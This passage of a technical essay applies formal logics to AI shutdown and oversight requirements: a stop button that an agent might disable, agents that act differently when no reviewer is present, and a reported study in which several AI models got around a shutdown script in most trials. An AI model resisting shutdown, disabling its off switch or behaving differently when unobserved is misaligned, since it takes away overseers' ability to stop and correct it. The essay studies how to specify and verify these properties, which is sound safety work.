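⋁ means "for at least one pair of attributes α and β of the application", and ◇→ is the "might" counterfactual. As before, K_a φ ("agent a knows φ") means that φ holds on every run that looks the same to a.

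The requirement distinguishes two versions of the hiring process. In one, applicants see the recruiter's preference after each round, and a rejected applicant can work out which application would have succeeded. In the other, the preference stays hidden. For any explanation the applicant proposes, there is a run that looks the same to them but in which the recruiter wanted something else, so they don't know that the explanation is right. Applicants can enforce the same outcomes in both versions, so no formula about what they can enforce is true in one version and false in the other.

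Moving ⋁ inside K_a weakens the requirement. The applicant then only has to know that some application would have worked, and this condition holds even when the preference is hidden. The original formula also allows explanations that name irrelevant attributes. The woman who applied for IT could be told "you would have needed to be a woman applying for sales", although only the job made a difference. To exclude such explanations, Finkbeiner and Siber add the requirement that neither attribute alone would have been enough.

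Each agent has its own similarity relation, so a designer can also rule out explanations that the applicant can't act on. If runs with a different gender don't count as alternatives for the applicant, the requirement fails whenever gender was the reason for the rejection. It can still hold under the recruiter's similarity relation.

Model checking is decidable for this logic, in which temporal, knowledge and counterfactual operators can nest freely. The known algorithm's complexity is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the nesting of knowledge and counterfactual operators. Finkbeiner and Siber note that this is no worse than for logics with only knowledge and time operators, and that the explainability formulas nest only a few operators. They had not yet built a tool.

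### A stop button

Suppose an operator can press a button at any step. One agent always halts after a press, one may halt or go on, and one ignores the button. A fourth agent disables the button before anyone can press it. The table compares three requirements:

- Some run with a press halts: ∃π. F (press_π ∧ F halt_π)
- Every press leads to a halt: ∀π. G (press_π → F halt_π)
- The operator can ensure halting: ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F halt

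| Agent | Some run with a press halts | Every press leads to a halt | The operator can ensure halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| halts after a press | holds | holds | holds |
| may halt or go on | holds | fails | fails |
| ignores the button | fails | fails | fails |
| disables the button | fails | holds | fails |

"Some run with a press halts" holds even for an agent that may keep running after a press, which is not what an operator wants from a stop button. "Every press leads to a halt" holds for an agent that disables the button, because no press ever happens. Only "the operator can ensure halting" holds for the obedient agent and fails for the others.

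This formula compares no runs. It concerns each outcome of the operator's strategy separately, so ordinary ATL\* can express it and there is no need for a hyperlogic. ATL\* can also require that the button keep working:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F halt

At every step of every run, the operator must still be able to ensure that the agent halts. An agent that obeys for an hour and then disables the button fails this version but passes the simpler one, because the operator could have pressed the button immediately.

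If the second agent flips a coin at every step after a press and halts on heads, it halts with probability 1. It still violates the ATL\* formula, because every flip comes up tails on one possible run.

The result also depends on whether the model fixes the agent's policy. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts a policy as not resisting shutdown if it could take evasive actions but doesn't select them. The formula can be true for such an agent if the model contains only the actions that its policy selects. If the agent is instead a free player in the game, the operator must succeed against every action available to the agent, so one evasive action can make the formula false.

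Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a fuller definition by Elliott Thornley: an agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to do great harm should perhaps encourage it. Thorstad also limits the requirement to specified circumstances, in particular those where the agent's actions "would lead to existential catastrophe". The word "would" must also be interpreted. If it means that at least one possible run is catastrophic, the requirement may always apply to a powerful agent, and if it means that every possible run is, the requirement may hardly ever apply.

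Some shutdown requirements do compare runs. *Human Control* (2023) defines an agent as shutdown aligned if there is no chance that it keeps running when a vigilant human would have requested shutdown. Leaving out probabilities, one could write

∀π. ∀π′. (alt(π, π′) ∧ F request_π′) → F halt_π

where alt means that the human is vigilant on π′ and nothing else differs before the request. The request occurs on one run and the halt on another, so ATL\* can't express this.

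### A reviewer who may be absent

Suppose an agent's possible actions must not depend on whether a reviewer is present. Let r be true at the start if there is a reviewer, and let c be true whenever the agent complies with its instructions. Consider an agent with three runs. In one, it is reviewed and always complies. In the other two, it is unreviewed, and it always complies in one and never complies in the other.

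A designer might require that every reviewed run have an unreviewed match:

∀π. ∃π′. r_π → (¬r_π′ ∧ G (c_π ↔ c_π′))

The agent passes, because it can also comply without a reviewer. The converse requires that every unreviewed run have a reviewed match:

∀π. ∃π′. ¬r_π → (r_π′ ∧ G (c_π ↔ c_π′))

Now the agent fails the requirement, because none of its reviewed runs matches the non-compliant run. The requirement also makes reviews informative. If the agent complies on every reviewed run and every unreviewed run has a reviewed match, then it also complies on every unreviewed run.

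The original requirement needs both directions, since an agent could also have options that it uses only under review. Together they are equivalent to

∀π. ∃π′. (r_π ↔ ¬r_π′) ∧ G (c_π ↔ c_π′)

This is the secrecy formula from the beginning, with the reviewer's presence as the secret bit. If an agent's possible actions don't depend on whether a reviewer is present, its actions never prove whether one was there.

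The formula doesn't require compliance, since an agent that may disobey whether or not it is reviewed still satisfies the formula. Nor does the formula require the two runs to have the same task. Suppose the agent refuses a harmless task when unreviewed but refuses only harmful tasks under review. Its refusal of a harmful task under review then counts as a match for its unreviewed refusal of the harmless one. Adding a requirement that the task be the same on both runs rules out this match.

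The requirement also does not limit how often an agent disobeys. An agent that disobeys in one in a million reviewed runs and half of its unreviewed runs satisfies both directions. In 1,000 trials of each kind, it would have a 99.9 per cent chance of complying in every reviewed trial and would disobey in about 500 unreviewed ones. Ruling out such an agent requires a logic that compares probabilities, such as HyperSt².

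### Choosing a formula

The examples suggest four questions to settle before writing a formula.

1. **Who picks the witness run?** If it only has to be possible, ∃ is enough. If particular agents have to bring it about, the formula needs a strategic quantifier for them. If it should be what would have happened with the least change, the designer has to define similarity.
2. **What does that party know?** An agent may know the whole of the given run, only its past, or only what its own sensors show. With limited observation, strategic requirements can become undecidable to check.
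3. **What must stay equal?** For the reviewer, this includes the task. A similarity relation answers this question implicitly, so someone should check which changes it treats as small.
4. **Does chance matter?** If a very rare witness would be worthless, the requirement needs probabilities, and the model must supply them.

In the stop-button requirement, the operator picks the run, knows what has happened so far, and must succeed whatever the agent does. No values have to match across runs, so ATL\* is enough to express the requirement.

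### From a model to a deployed agent

Model checking proves properties of a model. To check a counterfactual requirement, the model must contain the alternative runs as well as the runs that actually happen, whereas a log of past behaviour contains only the runs that happened.

The model also has to contain the right alternatives. As with the hardware fault that supplied a witness for GNI, a run that a modeller adds as a precaution can make a ∀∃ requirement hold in the model but not in the real system. Suppose the modeller isn't sure whether the three-run agent could disobey under review, and adds a run in which it does. The model then satisfies the reviewer requirement, but the real agent may violate it.

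Testing avoids the need for a model, but the evidence it can give depends on the quantifiers.

| Requirement | Can finitely many test runs prove it? | Can they refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some run with a press halts | yes, one is enough | no |
| Every press leads to a halt within ten steps | no | yes, one is enough |
| The operator can ensure halting within ten steps | no | only with a failed run for every operator strategy |
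| Every run has a match with the reviewer's presence reversed | no | no |

The last requirement is hyperliveness, so a missing match may always turn up in a later test.

Published shutdown tests mostly check the requirement "every press leads to a halt". Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept answering in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the models were told to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2 per cent.

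A single trial with resistance refutes the universal requirement for that model and those instructions, but a rate of 0 per cent doesn't prove it. Thorstad argues that the results are also weak evidence about other circumstances: the study used one task, which involved no serious harm, and most of the thirteen models showed little sign of resistance. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions included an explanation of how or why to shut down.

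Tests can put an upper bound on how often a failure occurs. If 1,000 independent trials show no failure, the true rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent. But this bound holds only for runs like those in the test, and an agent that behaves differently under review violates that assumption. The reviewer requirement would justify the assumption, but tests can't settle whether the agent meets it.

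### Proofs about code

Program logics avoid a separate model by reasoning about the program text. Beutner (2024), in *Automated Software Verification of Hyperliveness*, presents ForEx, a tool that proves ∀∃ requirements for programs with unbounded integers. A specification has the form

⟨Φ⟩ P₁ ~ P₂ ⟨Ψ⟩

For any two starting states that satisfy Φ, and any way P₁ can finish, P₂ must be able to finish so that the final states satisfy Ψ. The reviewer requirement for a program P becomes

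⟨r₁ ≠ r₂ ∧ task₁ = task₂⟩ P ~ P ⟨action₁ = action₂⟩

It covers both directions, since either copy may be the reviewed one. The starting states are all universally quantified, so the witness can differ only in the choices the program makes while it runs.

The difficulty is finding those choices. Suppose P₁ picks any number x of at least 9, P₂ picks any y of at least 2, and the two must end up equal. ForEx sets y to an unknown μ instead of guessing a value, records that μ ≥ 2, and has a solver check that for every x ≥ 9 some such μ equals x. The underlying rules keep every possible outcome for the universal copy, but for the witness copy they keep only outcomes that the program can produce, so an imprecise analysis can't supply a witness that the program lacks.

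For programs without loops, the method is complete, meaning that the final solver query is true exactly when the specification holds. For programs with loops, ForEx guesses how to align the loops, for example by matching each round of a loop that quadruples a number with two rounds of a loop that doubles it. ForEx proved ten small ∀∃ benchmarks in under two seconds each. An earlier tool, HyPA, took 1.8 to 10.1 seconds and needed the user to supply predicates. On another set, ForEx proved six of eight benchmarks, two of them with hints. The remaining two required a proof that a loop in the witness copy terminates, and ForEx doesn't support such proofs. It also can't show that a requirement fails, because that means proving an ∃∀ statement.

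ForEx handles arrays, but much ordinary software also allocates memory and follows pointers. In *Hyper Separation Logic*, Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier (2026) extend program logic to such code. Their assertions describe sets of states and allow quantifiers in any order, so the same logic can prove that a program meets a requirement or that it violates one. They prove GNI for a program that reads a secret list and builds a public one, masking each running total with a freshly chosen number. They also prove that GNI fails for a program that adds an arbitrary number of at most 9 to a secret and publishes the sum. An output of 25, for example, shows that the secret is at least 16.

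Gospodinov and colleagues checked the soundness of their rules in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their logic also makes it possible to reason about one part of memory at a time and carry over facts about the rest, including facts that relate several executions. These facts can't include the existence of an execution, because the code in between might never finish. They leave concurrency, termination and comparisons between different programs to future work. Both logics relate the start of a program to its end, so neither covers requirements on every step of an agent that runs indefinitely.

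### Learned policies

None of these proofs concerns a neural network. In a small program, r₁ ≠ r₂ compares two variables, but a language model has no variable for whether a reviewer is present and has to infer it from text. Compliance with an instruction is also hard to write as an expression that a solver can evaluate. Even with precise definitions, the solver would have to reason about billions of parameters, whereas ForEx's benchmarks are short programs.

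The existential quantifier can also make the reviewer requirement uninformative. A language model usually picks each word or word fragment at random, and unless the software cuts off unlikely options, every option has a probability above zero. Almost any text is then a possible answer to any prompt, so nearly every model satisfies the requirement. If the software always picks the most likely option instead, each prompt has one answer. A reviewed run and an unreviewed run with the same task then have to match exactly, and the requirement becomes a ∀∀ formula. For learned policies, a useful requirement between these extremes has to compare probabilities.

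Proofs are more realistic for the ordinary code around the model. If that code receives a flag that indicates whether a reviewer is present, one could use a program logic to prove that the flag never affects the prompt. The model's answers then can't depend on the flag, however the model works internally. But the proof covers only the flag, and the wording of the task may still reveal that a reviewer is present.
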